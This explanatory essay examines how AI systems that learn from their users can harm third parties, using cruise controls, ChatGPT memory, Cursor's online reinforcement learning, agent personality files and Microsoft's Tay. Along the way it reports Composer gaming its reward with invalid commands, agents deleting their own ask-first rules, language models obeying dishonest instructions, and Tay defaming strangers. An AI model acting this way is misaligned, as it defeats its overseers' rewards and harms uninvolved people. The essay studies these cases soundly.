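# Harm to third parties from AI systems that learn from their users

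## How users shape a system, and who counts as a third party

Some AI systems keep changing after they are sold because they learn from their users. *Based on driving style*, an entry in Kia's online owner's manual, describes a cruise control setting that bases the car's following distance, acceleration and reaction speed on how its owner drives. Suppose the owner follows other cars closely, and the cruise control learns to do the same. If the car in front swerves around a pedestrian who has stepped into the road, the owner's car has only that short gap in which to stop.

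This accident is hypothetical, and the real system might avoid it. When Hyundai, whose group includes Kia, announced the technology in 2019, it said it had programmed the system to avoid learning unsafe driving patterns. It did not say how short a gap counts as unsafe, and its own example of a driver keeping a short distance was slow driving in a city, where there are pedestrians. Within whatever limit Hyundai set, the gap reflects the preferences of whoever the system learned from. The pedestrian has never driven the car or given the system anything to learn from.

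The driver is a *user*, a person whose instructions, choices, ratings or example conduct change how a system behaves. The pedestrian is a *third party*, a person affected by the system's behaviour who did not use it or give it feedback. She is still a third party to this car even if she owns a learning car herself. Kia is the *maker*, the company that builds the system and decides how it may learn. *Taught conduct* is behaviour that comes from what a system's users did, not from what its maker specified. The *learning signal* is the information from users that the system is meant to match or increase, in this case the driver's own gaps and reactions.

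In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who took no part in deciding on it. For example, a car that has learned from a timid driver to leave long gaps benefits pedestrians by giving them more room than the factory setting would. The learning signal comes only from the driver, so it doesn't register costs or benefits to pedestrians.

### Four routes from user to system

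The most familiar way users shape a system is through retraining on pooled data. The maker collects what many people typed and how they rated the answers, trains a new version of the model on it, and gives that version to everybody. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT is trained on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and that business customers' data is excluded by default. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer may release the entire conversation for training. Anthropic introduced a similar choice for consumer plans of its assistant Claude in 2025. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), users had until 28 September to decide, and Anthropic keeps the data of those who agree for five years.

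Pooled retraining leaves behind both the stored conversations and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A user can delete a conversation, but not its effect on the weights. Anthropic warns in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that data from people who switch training off stays in models it has already trained and in training runs it has already started. Everyone who uses the next version receives the changed behaviour, presumably including people who opted out and businesses whose own data the maker never used. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, which helps a stranger whose name comes up in a chat but does little about behaviour that the model learns from the chats as a whole.

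Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, model this arrangement as a loop. The system produces an output, each user responds in their own way, and after some delay the responses are used to retrain it. The system may receive only the total at time *k*, y(k) = Σ yᵢ(k), where yᵢ(k) is the action of user *i*, or perhaps only a filtered version of that total. The total does not show each user's contribution, which is one reason nobody can simply subtract a single user's influence afterwards.

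Continuous updating shortens the feedback loop to hours. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that proposes a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with a keypress or ignores by typing on. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains on those responses, at over 400 million requests a day. "RL" is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a numerical reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The method needs data from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each version to learn from it. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.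 The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor has since applied the technique to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, checks the result against its own tests and releases it. In a trial against the earlier version, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

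Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor did not intend. Cursor had been discarding every example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. At another point it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the reward. A maker can change the reward or, in principle, restore an older version, but an individual user can do neither, and each change reaches everyone on the new version at once. The third parties here are the people who will depend on the finished software, and none of Cursor's published measurements comes from them.

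Per-user adaptation stores information about one person without changing the shared model. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources of this information: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process that picks useful details out of a user's history. It also reports OpenAI's figures for how well ChatGPT follows a user's preferences, which rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Users can undo most of this adaptation, but it takes some work, because deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

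Kia's learning cruise control is another example. It learns only while a person is driving, which presumably keeps it from learning from its own output. If the owner switches the function off, the car keeps the learned settings until the owner changes them by hand.

A *personality file* is a more open-ended form of the same thing. It tells an agent (an AI program that acts on its owner's behalf, for instance by sending messages or editing files) who it is and how to behave. The agent reads the file at the start of each session, and either the agent or its owner can edit it. OpenClaw is a widely known agent program, and the *SOUL.md template* in its documentation invites the agent to update the file as it goes and asks it to tell the user when it does. Some lines in the template protect outsiders, such as one about checking before taking public actions that nobody requested, but they can be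 edited like the rest. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* gives owners a prompt that has the agent rewrite its own file and delete every rule that sounds corporate. The agent could plausibly delete a rule about asking first along with the others. The guide does advise keeping operating rules in a separate file. The agent known as MJ Rathbun, whose conduct towards a stranger is discussed later, ran on a file of this kind.

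An owner who has prepared can easily undo such changes. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends keeping the files under version control so that the owner can recover an earlier personality. Per-user adaptation changes only that owner's agent, but it can still affect the people who receive the agent's messages, just as the car's settings can affect the pedestrian even though her own car doesn't have them.

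An assistant also adapts within a single conversation, without any change to its weights. A chat model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a user who has spent twenty messages complaining about his sister may get different advice about her than if he had asked without that history. ChatGPT's temporary chat isolates this kind of adaptation almost completely. With the "Unpersonalized" option, a conversation starts without existing memories or custom instructions, and OpenAI neither forms memories from it nor trains on it. Starting afresh ends the adaptation but does not undo what the user has already done, such as emailing his sister. If he saves the temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one under his usual settings. ChatGPT may then draw on it in later conversations, and OpenAI may train on it, so a remark in one chat can contribute to a model that serves everyone.

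### What taught conduct is not

A user can make a car drive aggressively without teaching it anything. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S manual, describes five speed profiles for the driver-assistance system, from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max, which is the fastest and changes lanes most readily. An owner who picks Mad Max is choosing behavior that Tesla designed. The car keeps that choice for the next trip, but it has learned nothing about how the owner drives. Other owners' driving may well affect the car's speed, however, because Tesla also uses historical data from other Tesla vehicles to set it. The manual gives no detail on what that data contains.

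Genesis' *Smart Cruise Control settings*, for the 2025 GV70, describes both kinds of behaviour. One option continuously learns the driver's style, while sliders in the same group let the driver set distance, acceleration and response speed by hand. To someone on the pavement, a short gap between cars looks the same whichever produced it. A personality file can also look like a setting, but the maker of a setting decides in advance what each option does. The owner of a personality file writes its content, so what an agent does because of that text is taught conduct.

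Deliberate misuse also differs from taught conduct, which involves a change in the system and typically a harm that nobody asked for. Someone who asks an assistant to forge a letter to a neighbour's employer is using it as a tool, and the assistant is unchanged afterwards. The two can overlap, as when people deliberately teach a learning system to insult strangers. This misuse also changes the system, and the next user may get insults they didn't want. Long conversations are harder to classify, because a user can coax an assistant step by step towards something it would have refused at the start.

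Other faults are present at sale. If a car brakes late for pedestrians at night, with every driver and from the first day, it did not learn to do so from a user. Composer's broken commands are an intermediate case, since the behaviour grew out of users' sessions but the flaw was in a reward that Cursor had designed. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an essay by scholars at the university's institute for human-centred AI, reduces the question to "Design or experience?" and predicts that the answer will often be both. Its example is an assistant that, after years of use by its owner, overhears a complaint about a coworker and posts damaging lies about the coworker online. The coworker might sue the owner, who might blame the manufacturer.

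Settling such a dispute would mean testing a fresh copy of the system in the same situation. If the fresh copy does the same thing, users did not teach the system that conduct. For a continuously updated model, the test would use the version from before the suspect update. The comparison also requires a record of what the system had learned by the time of the harm, and products differ widely in the records they provide. An OpenClaw owner who uses version control has a dated history of every committed change. ChatGPT can list sources beneath an answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer. In nearly every case, only the user or the maker has the record, and the injured person has no access to it or to a fresh copy.

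That imbalance matters because a fault at sale suggests the maker as defendant, while misuse suggests the person who misused the system. When a user selects a setting, both contributions are visible, because the maker described the option and the user chose it. When a user teaches the system its conduct, the maker wrote the learning rule and the user supplied the examples, so each can say with some truth that they never specified the act. The European Union's new product liability directive partly addresses this by making a product's ability to keep learning after sale one factor in judging whether it is defective. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) notes that the directive also introduces duties to disclose evidence and presumptions of defect. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it covers only products that reach the market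 after 9 December 2026, so it excludes cars and assistants already in use by then.

### Which systems learn after sale

According to their makers, few products on the market in 2025 and 2026 retrain a shared model around the clock, though Cursor's do. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or paid raters' work, and release a new model only every few months. Jain was generalising about competitors, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of customers' chats shows that users can substantially shape a model even if it doesn't change between releases. GitHub's account fits the point about releases, describing several major updates to the edit-suggestion model in its Copilot assistant since launch. Tesla also upgrades its driving system through software updates, and its manual describes only the car's suggested destination as based on the individual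 driver's habits.

Per-user learning after sale is much more common. The Kia and Genesis cruise controls learn on the road, ChatGPT's memory changes from one chat to the next, and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own instructions between sessions. A "frozen" system therefore has fixed weights, but its behaviour towards a particular user or the people around them may have changed a lot since the last release.

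EU law, too, can cover AI systems whose weights stay fixed. Under the AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never adapts can still qualify. Recital 12 of the Act, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that allows a system to change while in use. A cruise control that learns on the road clearly fits that description. It is less clear whether an assistant fits it if its weights stay fixed while its notes about the user grow.

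## Why learning from users leaves other people out

The learning signal comes only from users, so it leaves out externalities, the effects on people who aren't users. Economists' simple model of externalities applies almost unchanged to systems that learn from their users.

### The user's optimum and the joint optimum

Let *a* be how far a system goes in a direction its user likes, such as how closely a car follows the traffic or how hard an agent presses its owner's case in emails. The user's benefit is b(a), and the harm to everyone else is c(a). A system tuned to user approval settles on the *a* that maximises b(a). If it also counted that harm, it would maximise b(a) − c(a).

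In an example with invented units, the user's benefit is b = 6a − 0.5a² and the loss to others is c = 2a. The user's benefit grows at a rate of 6 − a, so it stops growing at a = 6. There the user gains 18 and others lose 12, for a net gain of 6. The net gain is largest when the user's benefit and others' losses grow at the same rate, so 6 − a = 2 and a = 4. There the user gains 16 and others lose 8, for a net gain of 8.

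Reducing *a* from 6 back to 4 lowers the user's benefit by 2 and the harm to everyone else by 4. The user loses so little because their benefit curve is almost flat near its peak, as any smooth curve is, so the step from 6 to 5 lowers their benefit by only 0.5. Approval pushes *a* up until a little more makes no difference to the user, and at that point even a slight harm to somebody else outweighs what the user gets from the last increase.

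Others still lose 8 at the joint optimum. The model adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them, so it allows some danger to pedestrians if drivers gain enough from it. Someone who thinks pedestrians have a right not to be endangered for a driver's convenience will want *a* to be lower than 4. Adding gains and losses also requires a common unit, which is hard to find for a few minutes saved and a broken leg.

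The same reasoning applies when outsiders benefit. Suppose *a* is the room a car leaves around cyclists, and cyclists gain 2a from it. The joint optimum is then 8, but the system still stops at 6 because that is the best value for its user.

### Users who care about other people

Most drivers care at least a little about pedestrians. Let *w* be the weight a user gives to harm to other people, from 0 if he ignores it to 1 if he counts it as much as harm to himself. He then chooses *a* to maximise b(a) − w·c(a). In the example this is 6a − 0.5a² − 2wa, which peaks at a = 6 − 2w. A system that learns from him learns his concern for others along with his other preferences.

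| Weight *w* on others' costs | Behaviour *a* | User's benefit | Others' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 17.875 | 11 | 6.875 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The total falls short of its best value by 2(1 − w)². Because 1 − w is squared, a user in this example who cares half as much about others as about himself (w = 0.5) removes three quarters of the shortfall. The weight can also be negative. A user who enjoys annoying people, with w = −0.5, teaches the system a = 7, and the total drops to 3.5.

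A user's concern for others helps only if the learning signal reflects it. Users can't weigh harm they don't know about. A user who gives harm to others full weight but notices only half of it teaches a = 5, the same as a user who notices all of it but gives it half weight. Some harms are so small or scattered that no user is likely to notice them, a problem discussed later. The signal may also be too crude to convey a user's concern. For example, a man who likes an assistant's advice about his sister but suspects it is unfair to her can't express both reactions with a single thumbs-up button.

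The outcome also depends on whether the system learns from one user or from many. Suppose two drivers have identical tastes, except that one has w = 0 and the other has w = 1. If each car adapts to its own driver, the cars settle at 6 and 4. If one system serves both drivers and maximises their combined approval, it settles at 5. Other people lose 10 per car on average in either case, but the shared system shifts some of that loss from people near the careless driver to people near the considerate one.

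### Why the maker may not correct the signal

A maker could include harm to other people in what the system optimises, as discussed later, but it has weaker commercial reasons to do this than to protect its customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the standard economics of product safety. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous avoid it or pay less for it, so the company bears part of the cost of harming them. People who never buy the product exert no such pressure. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, relative to its value to society.

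A brake fault endangers drivers as well as pedestrians, so drivers' concern for their own safety also helps protect pedestrians. Behaviour that an AI system learns from its users can lack this protection, because the customer may like the behaviour that endangers someone else. A maker that softened it would be giving its customers less of what they had shown they wanted.

Lawsuits and regulation can restore some of the missing incentive, though Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was uncertain who would be liable when an autonomous system injured the public. They also cautioned that the purely profit-driven company they described was a kind of worst case, since employees and investors often care about what a product does to people.

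Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, are less charitable and object to describing harm to outsiders as an unforeseen side effect. They argue that whoever controls a system also chooses its priorities, sometimes knowing that those priorities conflict with the well-being of people with less influence. One of their examples is the lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that exposed subscribers' private records. They doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without a legal duty to protect those records. The people exposed were customers, who could at least have cancelled their subscriptions, an option that outsiders don't have.

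### Russell's loyal machine

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, works out the consequences of w = 0. The book proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. This raises the question of which people, and Russell begins with a household robot, Robbie, that is loyal only to its owner, Harriet.

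In one of his scenes, Harriet has a wedding anniversary dinner on the same evening as a meeting with a secretary-general. Her robot, Robbie, solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. A scrupulous Harriet would hate this, and a robot that had learned her preferences would not do it. But if Harriet doesn't care about other people, nothing in Robbie's objective counts against delaying planes or stealing from strangers' bank accounts on her behalf. Outsiders are protected only by *w*, the weight the owner gives to their welfare, and they depend on that weight more as the machine becomes more capable.

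Russell thinks that laws holding Harriet liable for whatever her robot Robbie does, as a dog's owner is liable for a bite, would fail because they would give Robbie a reason to avoid detection rather than harm. Much of what a robot would do for an owner indifferent to other people is also legal. It would push in at the supermarket checkout whenever it could, and it would walk past a man having a heart attack to keep its owner's ice cream from melting. A society full of such robots would be intolerable, even though a single one would be only a nuisance.

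His objection to liability depends on the machine being able to plan ways to avoid getting caught. A cruise control that has learned to follow too closely can't hide it, so liability may work better for the simpler products on sale than it would for Robbie. The point about legal behaviour applies to both, since driving can be inconsiderate in many ways without breaking the speed limit or the rules of the road.

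Russell then considers a machine that gives equal weight to everyone's preferences, and finds that hard too. Adding up preferences requires comparing their strength between people, and there is no agreed scale for doing so. If one person got far more out of everything than anyone else, the machine would have to serve that person at everyone else's expense. A simple sum is also a problem when the machine's actions affect how many people will exist, because it may favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

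Some preferences also concern other people's misfortune. Russell describes a person's overall satisfaction as her own well-being plus a caring coefficient times the well-being of others. This coefficient is close to *w* in the model above, and it is negative for someone who enjoys another's suffering. Russell sides with the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that malice should get no weight. Envy and pride are harder to deal with, because much of people's enjoyment of their possessions and achievements comes from having more than their neighbours. A machine that gave this enjoyment no weight would ignore a great deal of what people want.

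The most practical difficulty Russell raises is what he calls the Somalia problem. Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot, Robbie, tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently than she needs dinner, then leaves to help them. Robbie may be right about whose need is greater, but nobody would buy such a robot, so no company would build it and people in Somalia would get no help from it. Russell concludes that the machine will need some special loyalty to its owner, or that society will have to compensate owners for what their machines do for others.

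Research on self-driving cars supports his view of what people would buy. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report six online studies about cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. Participants approved of these cars and wanted other people to buy them, but would have preferred to ride in a different kind themselves. The cars were imaginary, but these opinions suggest a market in which each buyer hopes that others will buy the cars that serve the greater good.

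An ordinary product doesn't have to solve all of Russell's problems. A cruise control only needs a tolerable balance between the driver's convenience and a pedestrian's safety, and a minimum following distance is a crude way to set one. But somebody has to choose that minimum, because the system can't learn it from the driver.

### Cheating through a machine

It takes experiments to find out how large *w* is in practice and what changes it. Most of the relevant ones use small games played for money. None reports a weight directly, but several show people teaching or instructing a machine when someone else will bear the loss.

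Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed 597 people in the United States ten die rolls on a screen and paid one cent for every point reported. The true rolls came to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and claiming a six every time earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

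- by writing a rule for each of the six possible rolls
- by picking one of three sets of example reports to train it on, which were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six
- by setting a dial with seven notches, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit"

About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated using rules, 50% using examples and 15% using the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first study.

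Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to deniability. Someone writing a rule has to state that a two should become a six, whereas someone picking a data set or a goal can get the same result without stating the lie. Deniability doesn't fully explain the results, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points with rules, which are explicit. The researchers had not expected that drop.

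The examples are the closest of the three to taught conduct, but even there the participants chose among ready-made data sets instead of supplying their own behaviour. The dial is a setting, like Tesla's speed profiles. Only one of its seven notches counted as honest, so the 15% honesty figure is close to the 14% or so that people would have produced by turning the dial at random. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on this way of counting honesty.

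Inflating a die roll harms nobody in particular, except perhaps whoever funds the research. In another study in the series, the loss fell on a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had a person or a language model declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. They strongly supported the Red Cross, rating it 5.7 on a seven-point scale, but some still asked for under-reporting. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

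That gap is small, and these participants gave their instructions in ordinary language. The researchers did not repeat the tax game with training examples or a dial, so no experiment had both the large drop in honesty and an identifiable victim. This limits what we can infer from the 50% figure about people who teach a system at a stranger's expense.

The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions did. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. These models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are old by now, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most. Unlike a human assistant, who can weigh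 a selfish employer's wishes against his own conscience, a machine has only the restraint that its maker or user has put there.

### Training an algorithm that strangers will meet

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, studied a situation closer to that of third parties. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides money between himself and an anonymous recipient, who has no say. According to the University of Frankfurt, participants played repeatedly, and their choices trained an algorithm that would make decisions for future participants in the same game. A selfish choice therefore hurt the recipient immediately and could hurt strangers later through the algorithm.

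People who knew about these later consequences behaved more generously, and chose equal splits more often, when the algorithm could someday decide against them too, but not when only strangers were at risk.

In terms of the model, telling people about c(a) did not raise *w*. They changed their behaviour when they faced a risk themselves, which turns part of the cost to others into a cost to the user. Product design seldom creates that risk. A driver is almost never on foot in front of his own car. If cars pool what they learn, he may well meet one that his driving helped to train, but his driving will have made a negligible difference to it.

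*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10. The other accepts or rejects the offer, and if they reject it, both get nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from another person. Participants in the training group saw a webcam icon and a caption reminding them that an AI was learning from their answers.

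The first experiment had 217 recruits. Those in the training group were told that they would face the trained AI in a later session, and they rejected unfair offers ($3 or less) more often than the control group did. They could have done this to get better offers for themselves later. The second experiment, with 339 recruits, therefore included a group who were told that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and its acceptance rate did not differ detectably from that of people training the AI for themselves.

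This generosity cost participants little, because the bonus was 5% of the amount earned in one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues also point out that participants may have expected others to return the favour, since they too might meet an AI that somebody else had trained. The researchers never told participants how the AI would learn. Rejecting a low offer teaches the AI fairness if it learns which offers people will accept, but participants had to guess that it worked that way.

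Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments with the same game and again found fairer behaviour during training, whether or not the trainers could benefit directly. They also invited people back and told them that no AI was learning this time, but those who had trained one before kept rejecting unfair offers. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In the same article, Kool cautions that the researchers did not ask people about their motives. He thinks the set-up may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair, with little thought for the future.

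A person who knows that a machine is learning from him may, for whatever reason, teach it something other than his usual behaviour. If a driver drove more carefully than usual while a car learned from him, the car would be safer for pedestrians than he normally is, at least until he forgot that it was learning and went back to his usual driving.

### Programming a car in advance

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, compared what people do at the wheel with what they tell a car to do beforehand. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) gives a total of 1,225 volunteers, who took part in computerised experiments. In each scenario they could run the car's air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the sake of the environment.

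People were more likely to turn off the air conditioning when they programmed the car in advance. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, this was true however selfish they considered themselves, and follow-up experiments with larger samples confirmed the result. De Melo and colleagues conclude that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent. Someone planning a journey has more attention to spare for other considerations than a hot driver at a red light.

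Kia's cruise control learns its settings from how the owner drives, but people in this experiment were less cooperative when they decided in the moment than when they decided in advance. If the finding carries over from air conditioning to following distance, a car would be more considerate if it asked its owner in advance how to treat other people than if it copied how he drives in traffic. None of these studies tested that.

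Other studies of delegation have had mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people hand over their decisions in a game about averting a shared loss. It also reviews contrary findings. In one experiment, people cheated about three times as often when dealing with a machine instead of a person. In another, which involved only humans, people who could choose an agent to give money away for them tended to pick the one who would give the least.

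### Why the results differ

Planning ahead doesn't by itself make people considerate. Köbis' participants also gave their instructions beforehand, and those who delegated cheated more than those who reported for themselves. In the car experiment, planning removed a temptation of the moment. In the die game, the money was as tempting beforehand as it was during the rolls, and delegating gave participants a way to take it without stating the lie themselves.

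Teaching also meant something different in each game. Participants in the ultimatum game who rejected a bad offer imposed a small punishment on someone who had just treated them unfairly, so they taught fairness by doing something they already wanted to do. In the dictator game, nobody had wronged the participants, and teaching generosity reduced their own share. This may be why Treiman's trainers behaved more fairly on behalf of strangers, while Klockmann's did so only when they were at risk themselves. People may teach consideration most readily when it feels like standing up for themselves, but this explanation is a guess, since the experiments differed in other ways too.

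The experiments do agree that *w* varies for the same user. It depends on how openly he has to state what he wants, whether he might suffer from the result, and when he decides. A company controls most of these conditions through the design of its product, so two companies with equally decent customers could end up with systems that treat outsiders quite differently.

The sums were tiny. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating in the die game and lose at most 15 cents by rejecting an unfair offer. Treiman and colleagues cite evidence that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so people might be less willing to train a fair AI if it cost them more. The effect of higher stakes on cheating is less clear, because people might find a bigger gain harder to resist or a bigger lie harder to excuse.

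Physical danger appears only in hypothetical form. In four experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, although the perceived risk of injury affected the choice. The scenario makes the pedestrians' interests obvious. In ordinary use, someone commuting in a car that adapts to him has probably forgotten that it does so, and will never see most of the people it affects.

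Köbis, Treiman and Klockmann all studied people who knew they were shaping a machine's behaviour, mostly over a few minutes. None of them let a product learn from its owner for months and then measured its effect on a bystander. Experiments on flattering assistants, discussed later, use more realistic systems, but none of these studies covers physical behaviour, such as how closely a car follows the one ahead.

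## Systems taught by many users at once

When many users teach one system, it can harm someone its current user has never heard of. Suppose a rumour leads a hundred people in a town to type a local builder's name into a search engine, followed by "fraud". The engine counts these searches and starts suggesting "fraud" to anyone who types his name. A woman who only wants his phone number sees the suggestion and hires somebody else. She had no part in the rumour, and the hundred people may only have wanted to know if it was true.

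Other kinds of pooled learning work the same way. The maker's software turns users' inputs into a change in a count or in a model's weights, and the changed system then serves everybody. The builder is involved only as the subject of other people's searches. He could offset those searches by typing his name with kinder words, but he would have to do it about a hundred times. Pooled systems can also harm people without mentioning them, as when navigation apps send traffic down a quiet street. A later section covers this kind of harm.

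### Why a few people can outweigh the rest

A system that learns from pooled feedback usually gives equal weight to each contribution rather than to each user. If user *i* gives mᵢ ratings with an average value of sᵢ, a system that follows the overall average moves towards Σmᵢsᵢ / Σmᵢ, so each user's weight is their share of all the ratings.

Suppose an assistant has a million users, and 1% of them rate one answer each in a month, producing 10,000 ratings. If 200 other users agree to rate 50 answers each, they also produce 10,000, so 0.02% of the users supply half of the ratings.

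It takes even fewer people to skew what a system learns about a narrow subject. If only 40 of the ordinary ratings concern answers about a particular town councillor, one person with a grudge can outnumber them by submitting 50. Celebrities have some protection because so many users ask about them, but very few users ask about most other people.

Real systems don't follow this arithmetic exactly. A maker can limit each account's influence, which weakens an organised group. But a neural network can apply what it learns on one subject to others, so a group may affect answers it never rated.

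### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. The design therefore combined learning from all users with adapting to each one.

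*Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) reports that Tay learned by analysing the tweets people sent it and incorporating their language. Some users tried to make it say offensive things. At first it repeated what they told it, but it soon made similar remarks unprompted. It called the game developer Zoe Quinn a whore and said that the comedian Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. It also denied the Holocaust, called for black people to be put in concentration camps and endorsed a genocide of Mexicans. Few of the people it insulted are likely to have helped teach it.

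Asking a system to repeat a phrase is closer to misusing a tool than to teaching it, because the system can repeat the phrase without changing. Tay's unprompted remarks are better evidence of learning. When a writer for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about failing to choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's, it replied that Swift "rapes us daily". But an outsider can't tell whether Tay got the idea from other users or from the data Microsoft gave it before launch.

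Microsoft took Tay offline within about a day. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not describe. He wrote that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot but had overlooked this specific attack, and that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Microsoft already had a similar bot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and had wanted to see how the idea would fare in a different culture.

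### Whether to blame the maker or the teachers

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, think that Microsoft's explanation does not excuse the release of Tay. Ordinary software is fixed when it is released, and somebody understands the code well enough to trace an error to its cause. Software that learns keeps changing after release, and its developers may be unable to explain what it does. Microsoft may have been unable to foresee this particular attack, but it should have expected Tay to behave in ways it could not predict. They write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse" and consider it reckless to have released Tay to the public in that state.

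They want developers to first run such software with volunteers in a controlled setting, to test it for longer than other software, and to be open about what they don't know. They also call for something like the boards that review university research on human subjects, partly because the risks fall on people who never agreed to take part. Their example is a fatal 2016 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to tell a white lorry from the sky. Autopilot did not learn from its users, but the crash involved a lorry driver who, unlike the Tesla driver, had not chosen to use it.

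Miller and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that human monitoring would have kept all of Tay's offensive tweets from the public. Scherer puts Tay's output at nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, or about 4,000 an hour, which is far too many for a small team to approve one by one. Microsoft would have had to slow Tay down or give it a smaller audience. Either was possible, and both are close to the controlled start that Miller and colleagues recommend.

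Their main argument is also very broad. No maker can fully predict a system that learns, so applying the argument strictly would mean condemning harmless products too. It applies best to systems like Tay, which could publicly insult people who had no way to opt out.

Others blamed the people who taught Tay. Braverman (2016) wrote in *Sad day for AIs everywhere* that the internet had taught it bad habits, and quoted a news report that its racism was "not a product of Microsoft or of Tay itself". Scherer noticed the same tendency in news headlines, and he has some sympathy for designers. Rules of politeness vary between cultures and situations, so nobody can program them all in advance. Restrictions that stop a system from learning bad things may also stop it from learning good ones. A warning label would not have deterred people who wanted to corrupt Tay.

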